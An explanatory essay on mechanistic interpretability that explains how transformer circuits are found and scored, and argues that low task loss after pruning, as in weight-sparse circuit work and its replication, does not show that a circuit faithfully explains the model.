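# Why low task loss does not show that a circuit explains a model

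## What a circuit is and how it is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its answers. A large network does too many things to explain at once, so researchers usually take a single narrow behaviour, such as closing a string in code with the right kind of quotation mark, and look for the part of the network that produces it, which they call a circuit. They do this search, known as circuit discovery, by hand or with an algorithm, and either way they need a test for candidate circuits. A common test is to switch off everything outside the candidate and check whether the network still does the task. If its error on the task (the loss) stays low, the candidate passes.

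How much evidence a passing score provides depends on what the researcher switches off, what replaces it, and which two things the loss compares.

### A transformer as a graph

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a channel that the model's layers share. At each position in the text, the stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the sum into logits, a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits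 into probabilities for the next token.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream at every position. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at earlier positions to get the attention pattern, a set of weights $A_{ij}$ that determine how strongly it reads from each position $j$. It then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_O$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. A circuit can keep the part of a head that determines what it moves (the values) but omit the part that determines where it reads from (the queries and keys).

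The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function and writes the result back.

Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer and again before the final logits. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because it can be folded into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. This omission is harmless for an intact model, but less so for one with most of its parts switched off. Removing many nodes shrinks the stream, so the last normalisation multiplies whatever remains by a larger factor. A few surviving nodes that raised the right answer's logit only slightly can then end up raising it a lot. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* measured this shrinkage in pruned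 models.

Because the stream is a sum, it is easy to redraw the model as a graph. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the initial embedding. Every term in the sum is an edge, a connection from one unit's output to another unit's input, and it exists even when many layers separate the two. The edges add up quickly. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads that has become the laboratory mouse of this field, has 32,491 of them by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. A circuit is a subgraph, and a mask is the list of on/off choices that picks it out.

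What counts as a node varies a lot. In many studies, a node is a whole attention head or a whole MLP layer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller nodes, which are individual neurons, single channels within an attention head, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is one nonzero weight. The paper's weight-sparse models have most weights fixed at zero, which keeps the number of edges small. One neuron that reads one channel and writes one channel counts as three nodes and two edges. The paper's circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, but this does not make it similar in size to a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small.

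### Running a circuit by itself

Nobody can run a subgraph by just deleting the rest, because the remaining nodes still expect inputs. Something has to stand in for each missing signal, and supplying that stand-in is what ablation means. Hanna and colleagues give the general recipe. The input to a node $v$ becomes

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \big[\, i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $i_e$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if not, $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ is the replacement. With every edge on, this is the original model. With every edge off, only replacement values reach the output, which gives the empty circuit. It is easy to miss that $z_u$ comes from the *current* run. The kept nodes do not replay what they did in the original model. They recompute, on inputs that are now partly artificial.

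The three usual replacements have quite different effects, as a toy example shows. Suppose a node outputs 6 when the name in a prompt is female and 4 when it is male. A later node subtracts 5 from that output, and a positive result means "she" while a negative one means "he". If the prompt has a female name, the later node's result in the original model is +1.

- Zero ablation replaces the 6 with 0. The later node gets −5, a signal for "he" five times stronger than any real prompt produces.
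- Mean ablation replaces it with 5, the average over equal numbers of both kinds of name. The later node gets 0 and learns nothing about gender.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the node's value on another prompt. If that prompt has a male name, the later node gets −1, a perfectly ordinary signal for the wrong answer.

Resample ablation is also called activation patching, causal tracing or interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

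The toy case illustrates the main objection to zero ablation, that zero is an arbitrary value and later nodes may depend on the average as a built-in constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose mean ablation for that reason. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue instead that zero is the strict choice and that the others leave information behind. Mean and resample ablation do leave information behind, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Both remove only what varies across the reference prompts, so the circuit is given anything constant across those prompts and need not compute it. Researchers also choose between ablating a node, which hides its output from every later node, and ablating an edge, which hides it from only one. Miller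 and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### What the scores measure

Once the pruned model (the original network with everything outside the circuit ablated) produces outputs, someone has to turn them into a number. Write $p_M(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the original model $M$ gives to token $y$ after prompt $x$, and $p_C(y\mid x)$ for the same thing from the pruned model with circuit $C$. The task loss is the cross-entropy with the correct answer $y^*$:

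$$L_{\text{task}}(C) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\big[\log p_C(y^*\mid x)\big].$$

Some studies use a binary version of the loss, which is computed from only two candidate answers after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. In both versions, a loss of zero is perfect. Gao and colleagues prune to a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

KL divergence puts the original model's probabilities where the correct answer was:

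$$D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p_M(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_M(y\mid x)}{p_C(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

Task loss compares the circuit's output with the right answer, and its formula does not include the model's output distribution, $p_M$. KL divergence compares the circuit's output with the model's. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the original model gives the right one a probability of 0.60. A circuit that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of 0 and a task loss of 0.51. A circuit that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 has a KL divergence of 0.56 but a task loss of only 0.05. Anyone selecting on task loss would therefore keep the second circuit and discard the exact copy. The conflict is sharper on prompts that the model gets wrong, because there a circuit can lower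 its task loss only by departing from the output of the model it is supposed to explain.

Logit difference sits somewhere between. It is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, averaged over prompts, and by itself it says nothing about the original model. To bring the model in, researchers normalise. If $m$ is any such score and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, then

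$$\text{normalised faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than an empty circuit, and 1 means that it equals the full model. Scores can exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit at 3.48, with a logit difference far above the full model's. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the neurons outside the circuit were, on balance, suppressing the answer, and ablating them removed that suppression. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single search on a task where the full model scores about 3.55. They recommend KL divergence because a search can over-optimise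 a task score until the circuit does the task better than the model. A normalised KL score, such as the one in *MechRL* (2026), cannot exceed 1, because 1 means a perfect match with the full model and 0 corresponds to the empty circuit.

Yu and colleagues object that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task, so they score task accuracy instead. Task accuracy is a reasonable way to test whether a subnetwork can do the task, but it is poorly suited to finding out how the model does it.

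A circuit's score depends on how large the circuit is allowed to be, so some benchmarks measure normalised faithfulness over a range of sizes and summarise the resulting curve as a single area. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes the two standard measures. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1. Only the distance penalises a circuit for outperforming the model.

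### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit is the one Wang and colleagues found by hand for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and ran the model on 100,000 of them. It scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, but the right name got an average probability of only 49%. The model's own task loss over the full vocabulary is therefore at least 0.71. A circuit that reached 0.15 on these prompts would be much better at IOI than GPT-2 small.

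Their circuit has 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John", read from the first, and record where the repeated name appeared. Previous token heads and induction heads together produce much the same signal in two steps. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) move this signal to the end of the sentence and write it into the queries of the name mover heads, which makes those heads attend less to "John". The name movers then read mostly from "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The other two classes are negative name movers, which make the model less likely to output the name they read from, and backup name movers, which copy the name only when the regular name movers are ablated.

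The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits. They replaced the signal along one direct path at a time with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Then they checked what the heads do, which gives evidence separate from any score of the whole circuit. The name movers, for example, gave the correct name an average attention of 0.59. In a test of whether a head copies whatever name it reads, all of them succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

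For the circuit as a whole they set three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference of the pruned model under mean ablation.

Faithfulness asks that $|F(M) - F(C)|$ be small. It came to 0.46, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit is complete if it and the model still behave alike after the same components are removed from both, so $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. A faithful circuit can fail this test. A model might run two identical subcircuits side by side and answer if either one fires. Either subcircuit alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of what the model uses. If that subcircuit is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model can still answer using the other one. Something like this happens in GPT-2 small, where ablating all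 the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. The circuit looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched greedily for the worst subset, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

Minimality requires every node to contribute to the score. For each node $v$, there should be some set $K$ such that removing $v$ as well as $K$ changes the score noticeably compared with removing $K$ alone. Every head passed, though for some the change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

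They also scored a smaller version of the circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, if anything better than the full circuit's 0.46, but random knockouts exposed it as incomplete much more easily. A researcher with only the faithfulness score would have had no reason to look for the missing heads.

Later papers often use "completeness" more simply, to mean that the model fails at the task once the circuit is removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, reports this as "necessity", along with KL divergence, accuracy with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the fraction of edges kept.

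### Letting an algorithm search

Hand analysis of this kind is slow, and most recent circuits come from algorithms. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC starts from the full graph, works back from the output towards the input, and cuts each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. On a task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. But it has to run the model again for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. They multiply the change in each edge's activation by the gradient of the score, then keep the edges with the largest products. The estimates are rough (on one task they explained only 27% of the variance in the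 true effects), and the method cannot use KL divergence, whose gradient is exactly zero when nothing is ablated. Hanna and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by averaging gradients over inputs blended from the clean and corrupted prompts. Other methods learn a mask. They give every node or edge an adjustable switch and train the switches, with the model's weights frozen, to keep some loss low while the circuit shrinks. Bhaskar and colleagues train on KL divergence and have applied their method to a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.88 million edges. Gao and colleagues train on task loss, and the only thing that ties the result of such a search to the original model's behaviour is that the circuit must be built from the model's own weights.

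### Sufficient, matching, or the mechanism

Three different claims can stand behind the sentence "this circuit explains the behaviour".

The weakest claim about a circuit is that it is sufficient for the task, meaning that it still gets the right answers when the rest of the model is ablated by a specified method. Low task loss directly supports this claim, but the claim can be true for uninteresting reasons. On the war-dates task, for example, a subgraph that answered "99" to every prompt would nearly always be right without comparing any years.

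A stronger claim, output faithfulness, is that the circuit matches the model's outputs, including its mistakes and uncertainty. KL divergence would easily expose the "99" subgraph, because GPT-2 small spreads its probability over many valid years. But a better KL score does not guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model more often on new prompts. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods and checked how often each gave the same answer as the original model on unseen prompts (for the war dates, they checked whether the answer was a valid later year). In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better KL score did worse on that check. They attribute part of this to the recomputing described above. Ablation changes the inputs of the kept nodes, so a circuit may score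 well because it happens to work well with the replacement values. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 hand-picked reversals, the order of the two circuits flipped back in 96.

The strongest claim about a circuit is mechanistic faithfulness, which means that when the original model runs unmodified, these nodes compute the answer in this way. The scores defined above can't establish this because they only compare outputs. Two programs can sort every list identically by different methods, and comparing their outputs won't show which method either one uses. Gao and colleagues also remove the circuit and check that the model fails. This adds evidence because, as *Slaying the Hydra* points out, a faithfulness score alone shows what a circuit can support, not how far the intact model depends on it. *Sparse Transformer* includes cases in which a small circuit reproduces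 a prediction, but ablating it leaves much of the predicted word's probability in place. Even when the model does depend on a set of nodes, they may do one job in the intact network and another in the pruned one. Showing that the model does the task this way, and not just that the subgraph can, requires evidence from inside the network, or from prompts and interventions that the search did not optimise for.

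## Pruning a model to a target loss

The method that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2025 produces circuits small enough to draw in full on one page, with a plausible label on nearly every node. This readability makes searching on task loss more of a worry, because readers can easily take such a drawing for the model's own way of doing the task. The circuits are so small partly because the researchers train the model in an unusual way, and partly because they then search it with a pruning algorithm. Most of the criticism concerns the pruning.

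### Training a model with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, and its activations rarely match a concept a person could name. Gao and colleagues expect that a model whose neurons have only a few connections each will not spread one concept over many channels. They train with a standard optimiser, but after every step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The fraction of nonzero weights shrinks over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at various points in the network.

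Most of Gao and colleagues' experiments use models with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. They trained the models on Python code written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. The data contains 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more ordinary code. Training and running these sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as it does for dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues present them as models to study and don't expect anyone to build a frontier system this way.

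They wrote 20 tasks by hand, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to close a list with "]" or "]]", depending on how deeply the list is nested. In a third, it has to follow a variable with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the code defined the variable as a set or a string. The target loss is 0.15. The prompts come in pairs, one for each answer, so a circuit that ignores the prompt can do no better than giving each answer a probability of one half, which results in a loss of 0.69.

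### The search, step by step

The search learns a mask for a trained model. The researchers insert switches after each normalisation step, after the query, key and value activations, after the MLP neurons, and where each layer writes to the residual stream. Each switch controls one node and has the same setting for all prompts and all positions in the text.

Each node $i$ gets one learned number, $\tau_i$, which starts as random noise and stays between −1 and 1. A step function converts it into the mask value $m_i$, which is 1 when $\tau_i$ is above zero and 0 otherwise. Nodes with a mask value of 0 are mean-ablated. The averages come from the pretraining data, which is Python code in general, where Wang and colleagues took theirs from sentences built like the task's own. The search adjusts the $\tau_i$ to minimise

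$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

the cross-entropy on the task plus a fixed price $\lambda$ for each node that stays on. Roughly speaking, a node is worth keeping if it lowers the loss by more than its price.

Ordinary gradient descent fails on this objective because a step function is flat on either side of its jump, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and no $\tau_i$ would move. The usual workaround, which Gao and colleagues adopt, is to use the real step function in the forward pass and the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, in the backward pass. The loss is therefore always that of an on/off circuit. The resulting gradient is biased, but it is good enough to train on.

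Training rarely ends exactly at the target loss of 0.15, so the researchers then adjust the number of nodes by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes until they find the one that gives that loss. This size is sometimes far from the one training reached. They also find that these circuits are often badly calibrated, with probabilities that are too high or too low even when the answers are ranked correctly. So they fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, using 16 steps of a standard optimiser.

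The pruning procedure has eight settings and gives poor results unless they are tuned. For each combination of model and task, an automatic tuner runs 32 rounds of eight pruning jobs, 256 in total.

Gao and colleagues prune every circuit to a loss of 0.15, so that number is not a finding about any particular circuit. The circuits differ in size, which the researchers use as their main measure of interpretability. At every target loss they tried, their search found much smaller circuits than a baseline that ranks nodes by gradient-based estimates of their importance. But the search will just as readily find a subgraph that does the task differently from the model, if that subgraph is smaller.

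The choice of target loss can matter too. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, adapted this step to transformers that predict the next move in a formal proof. They kept the smallest circuit whose loss fell within a budget, then compared circuit sizes between models that had started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. Raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.08 changed the models' ranking by circuit size. This is less of a concern for Gao and colleagues' main comparison, because they varied the target loss over a wide range and the sparse models had the smaller circuits throughout.

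### What the fitted scale and shift change

Gao and colleagues write that they are unsure whether the final rescaling is principled in general. Rescaling can bring a circuit to the target loss without changing anything inside it. Suppose a string-closing circuit always gives the correct quotation mark a logit 0.1 higher than the wrong one. Its probability for the right answer is 52.5% and its loss is 0.64, hardly better than guessing. If the researcher multiplies the logits by 20, the gap becomes 2, the probability rises to 88%, and the loss drops to 0.13, which is low enough to pass.

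A shift that moves the two answers' logits by different amounts can even change which answer the circuit predicts. Take a circuit whose logit for the double quote exceeds its logit for the single quote by 3 on double-quote prompts and by 1 on single-quote prompts. It always predicts a double quote, so it is wrong on half the prompts. Subtracting 2 from the double-quote logit changes the gaps to +1 and −1, which makes the circuit right on every prompt. Then doubling the logits brings the loss to 0.13.

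A fitted scale and shift cannot separate two kinds of prompt if the circuit gives the same logits on both. A circuit that reaches the target loss must therefore contain information about which answer is right, which is notable for a dozen nodes. But the loss of 0.15 was measured with the fitted scale and shift applied, so it does not show that the circuit alone would produce the right answers with any confidence, let alone with the original model's confidence. Showing that the circuit reproduces the model's output would require comparing its raw probabilities with the model's.

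The rescaling can also compensate for missing parts. In the model that Gao and colleagues studied for bracket counting, a late MLP layer reads a channel that marks nested lists and uses it to compute the output logits. Removing this layer raises the loss, but scaling up the channel compensates and makes the layer dispensable. Gao and colleagues note that this is equivalent to the scale and shift that their pruning algorithm fits. To check that the layer does something simple, they replaced its output with a linear function, which raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.000058 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), compared with 0.000269 for setting it to zero. The simplification is reasonable for a reader who wants the gist of the algorithm, but the finished circuit omits a layer that the intact model uses.

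### The evidence for the circuits

Gao and colleagues took a dense and a sparse model with similar pretraining loss, pruned both for each task, and averaged the circuit sizes. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the model wider lowered its pretraining loss and made its circuits smaller.

Size here means the number of edges, and a model with few nonzero weights has few edges between any set of nodes. Its circuits could therefore have fewer edges without involving fewer nodes. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then looked for the circuits behind individual classes using masks learned much as Gao and colleagues learn theirs. The pruned models' circuits had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights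 than the dense model's, but slightly more nodes. The dense model's circuits used 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. However, Zhang's models became sparse only after training, and Zhang fitted the masks to the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, so the result doesn't refute the 16-fold figure for models that were sparse from the start. It does mean that an edge count alone isn't enough to tell whether those models' circuits are simpler.

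For the removal test, Gao and colleagues mean-ablated only the circuit's nodes, a tiny fraction of the network. This made the task loss far worse, and removing larger circuits did slightly more damage than removing smaller ones. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), accordingly describes the connections in the string-closing circuit as both sufficient and necessary for the task.

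This result does not necessarily hold for other weight-sparse models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2 small, with about 68% of its weights at zero, as a baseline for their own method. They removed its circuits for four tasks and measured how far the score of the right answers fell relative to the wrong ones. On two tasks, comparing dates and choosing a gendered pronoun, the sparse model did about as well on this test as their own method. On IOI and a task of completing Python documentation, removing the circuit barely lowered the relative score and sometimes raised it. However, Yan and colleagues chose the nodes by a gradient-based ranking, a kind of selection that learned masks easily outperformed in Gao and colleagues' comparison. Their model was also much less sparse than Gao and colleagues'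 models. The failure may therefore come from the selection rather than the training, but either way the removal test has to be run for each circuit.

### Closing a string

The best illustration of what the method can deliver is the 12-node, 9-edge circuit for closing strings. It works in two steps.

Two neurons in the model's first MLP layer respond to opening quotation marks, one to double quotes and the other to single quotes. Together they write to two residual channels. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where a quote is. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so it records which kind it is.

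An attention head in layer 10 uses the "where" channel for its keys and the "which" channel for its values. The final token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, whose key is large, and copies its value. A positive result favours a closing double quote, and a negative result favours a closing single quote.

Gao and colleagues tested parts of this description outside the task. Replacing the query with a true constant on all pretraining text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query, so treating the query as constant is a good but inexact approximation. They also found that, across the pretraining data, the head's output channel was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked this node because it was so clean, and that others in the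 circuit are less so. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

A researcher spent about a day on this account, including time deleting leftover nodes by hand and testing the descriptions with activation patching. Gao and colleagues did the same for two more tasks, and chose all three because they seemed simple. They could only partly interpret the circuit for the third task, tracking whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and fetch the type.

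### Counting brackets and predicting a failure

The bracket-counting circuit was also used to predict the model's mistakes. It has a detector that is active on every "[". An attention head in layer 2 has queries close to zero, so it attends equally to all earlier tokens. Its output is therefore the detector's average over the text so far. A head in layer 4 then compares this average with a threshold. If the average is above the threshold, the model predicts "]]", which closes a nested list.

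Averaging is a poor way to count opening brackets. Suppose each "[" contributes 1 and every other token 0. After $n$ tokens with $b$ opening brackets, the average is $b/n$. In a text of 20 tokens, two brackets give 0.10 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold between these values separates nested lists from flat ones. But an unmatched "[" earlier in the file should also raise the average and make a flat list look nested. In a text of 100 tokens, two brackets give 0.02, so a long nested list should look flat.

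The unpruned model made both mistakes. A code comment containing a stray "[" led it to close a flat list with "]]". When the researchers lengthened a nested list to as many as about 70 elements, the model stopped predicting the correct "]]", and its errors varied with the strength of the channel that carries the average.

This is stronger evidence than the task loss, because the search never saw such prompts and the predictions could easily have been wrong, but it supports some parts of the circuit more than others. Similarly capable dense models also fail on long lists, which suggests, as Gao and colleagues point out, that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models. But any mechanism that averages over the text would fail in this way, so the failure alone does little to confirm these particular nodes. The match with the channel's activation ties the mistake to this circuit.

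Gao and colleagues also modified the pruning algorithm's output to get the circuit that made the predictions. They removed an attention layer between the two heads, which amplifies the averaged signal, and scaled up the earlier head's output to compensate. They justified this with another replacement test. Replacing the layer's contribution with a linear function of the earlier signal raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while setting the contribution to zero raised it by 0.004. They warn that such rescaling can hide real complexity if researchers use it freely.

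Gao and colleagues also tried to extend their findings to dense models. They trained a sparse model jointly with "bridges", learned maps that translate activations between the sparse model and an existing dense model at each layer. In one test, they gave the dense model a double-quoted string and used the bridges to translate a change in the sparse model's quote-type channel into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

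### The authors' own doubts about mean ablation

The paper is not entirely consistent about how much its tests establish. The main text says that mean ablation verifies that the circuits "faithfully implement the model's underlying computations". But the limitations section calls mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and says that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022.

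An appendix explains the gap. One of causal scrubbing's two requirements concerns the nodes inside the circuit. If a researcher claims that a neuron's value above some threshold means "this variable holds a string", then swapping one such value for another should make no difference. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. It worked for some tasks but not for others, such as bracket counting, where one node has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

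The other requirement is that the nodes outside the circuit be irrelevant to the task, so giving them any values they take on pretraining text should not affect performance. Mean ablation tests only one value per node. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the full requirement much harder to meet, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

Gao and colleagues still defend mean ablation as a reasonable compromise. Freezing nodes at their averages can put the network into a state that no real prompt produces, but they argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes, and that even then it should hurt performance much more often than help it. This is plausible for a randomly chosen circuit, but the pruning algorithm keeps whichever mask gives the lowest loss for its size. If an unnatural state helps in only a few cases, the algorithm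 will tend to select those cases. Their other safeguard, removing the circuit and checking that the model fails, guards against leaving out something essential, but it doesn't test whether the frozen averages improve the circuit's performance.

They have a better argument against the main alternative, activation patching between the two prompts of a pair. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves every signal about the name intact. The circuit can then omit the step that carries the name to the end of the text. Under mean ablation, the circuit has to include that step, because an average over general Python code contains no particular name. Patching gave better scores in their early experiments, but the circuits were less satisfying to read.

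### A replication on short stories

In February 2026 Jacob Drori posted a replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Drori applied the method to English text instead of code, and trained four small two-layer models on 2 billion tokens from the SimpleStories dataset.

| Residual channels | Fraction of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
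|---|---|---|
| 128 | all (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The training recipe was close to the original, as was the pruning algorithm, except that Drori set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages because this usually gave smaller circuits. There were three tasks:

- Pronoun matching: "when leo ran to the beach, he" or "when mia was at the park, she". The prompts use ten common names from the stories, five male and five female.
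- A simplified IOI task: "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The pronoun has to match the first name, and in every prompt that the search used, the two names had opposite genders.
- Question marks: "why do you want that key?" or "that is why I want the key." The model has to choose the final punctuation.

For pronoun matching, Drori computed the loss over the whole vocabulary. The other two tasks use the binary version.

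The sparse models' size advantage mostly held up. On pronoun matching and IOI, all three had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given loss. On question marks, only two did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so on the first two tasks the advantage can't be just a by-product of having fewer weights, as it was in Zhang's vision models. The comparison is still rough. The models differ almost threefold in their number of nonzero weights, which Drori regrets. The question-mark prompts include only sentences on which the dense model was already confident and correct, which may have favoured it on that task.

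The circuits also looked interpretable. In the IOI circuit of the 1,024-channel model, one attention head attends mostly to the beginning of the prompt, where the first name is. Male names contribute a negative value to its output and female names a positive one, and a positive total suppresses "him". The question-mark circuit detects word order in a similar way. Its value channel is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns, and its head also attends more to earlier words. "Do you" therefore gives a positive total and "you do" a negative one, which works fairly well as a test for questions in simple English. Drori suspected that this explanation was missing something, because the head's bias toward earlier words was only approximate.

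Drori based these descriptions on activations in the pruned model. In the original model, some nodes in the circuits behaved quite differently, and one attention head had a pattern that its circuit lacked. The same search found a small circuit for a nonsensical task. Many of the IOI circuits it found failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model usually got those prompts right.

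## Why many subgraphs can reach the same loss

There are general reasons to expect failures like the ones Drori found. Task loss is a single number averaged over a finite set of prompts, while GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges allow $2^{32{,}491}$ different masks. A loss between 0 and 10, recorded to nine decimal places, can take only about ten billion values, so vast numbers of masks must share the same recorded loss. The relevant case here is two different circuits that both come within a set tolerance of the model's performance, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls circuit non-uniqueness.

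Counting alone doesn't prove that different circuits often reach the same low loss. Most masks presumably damage the model badly, so the masks that share a loss value could all have high losses. But several mechanisms can bring very different circuits to the same low loss.

Averaging loss over prompts can hide changes in behavior, because increases on some prompts can cancel decreases on others. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives a simple example. A program receives a list of digits followed by a final entry of either 1 or −1. It should return the sum, but it always returns 2 too much, so its average error is 2. A researcher wrongly claims that the program ignores the final entry, and tests this by replacing that entry with the final entry of another random list. Half the time the entry stays the same, and so does the error. A quarter of the time a 1 becomes a −1, which lowers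 the output by 2 and gives an error of 0. In the remaining quarter a −1 becomes a 1, which raises the output by 2 and gives an error of 4. The average error is still 2, so the false claim passes the test.

The swap is a small version of causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*, but any score that averages over prompts has this weakness. Checking each prompt separately would have exposed the mistake. The risk is greater when the original model does badly on the task, because a wrong explanation can then more easily offset worse results on some prompts with better results on others.

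### Contributions that cancel

Effects can also cancel within a single prompt. The residual stream is a sum, so components can push the answer in opposite directions. Suppose five components add +3, +2, −4, +1.5 and −0.5 to the logit difference between the right answer and the only alternative. The total is 2, which gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.127.

| Components kept | Logit difference | Task loss |
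|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 0.127 |
| +2 | 2 | 0.127 |
| +3 | 3 | 0.049 |
| +3, +2 and +1.5 | 6.5 | 0.0015 |

The +2 component alone gives each of the two answers the same probability as the full model does, so its loss is the same and the KL divergence between them is zero. The other four components do affect the output. Removing only the +3 component would make the model get the answer wrong, and removing only the −4 component would triple its logit difference. But the four add up to zero, so ablating them together changes nothing. Of the 32 possible circuits (counting the empty one and the full model), 13 have a loss below 0.15, and 11 of those have a lower loss than the full model.

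In a comment on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher reported that their team had seen results like Drori's when pruning graphs built by parameter decomposition, a method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts. The researcher suggested that a search over a very large graph can get almost any desired output from very few nodes, because it can ablate important nodes whose effects cancel in the right way.

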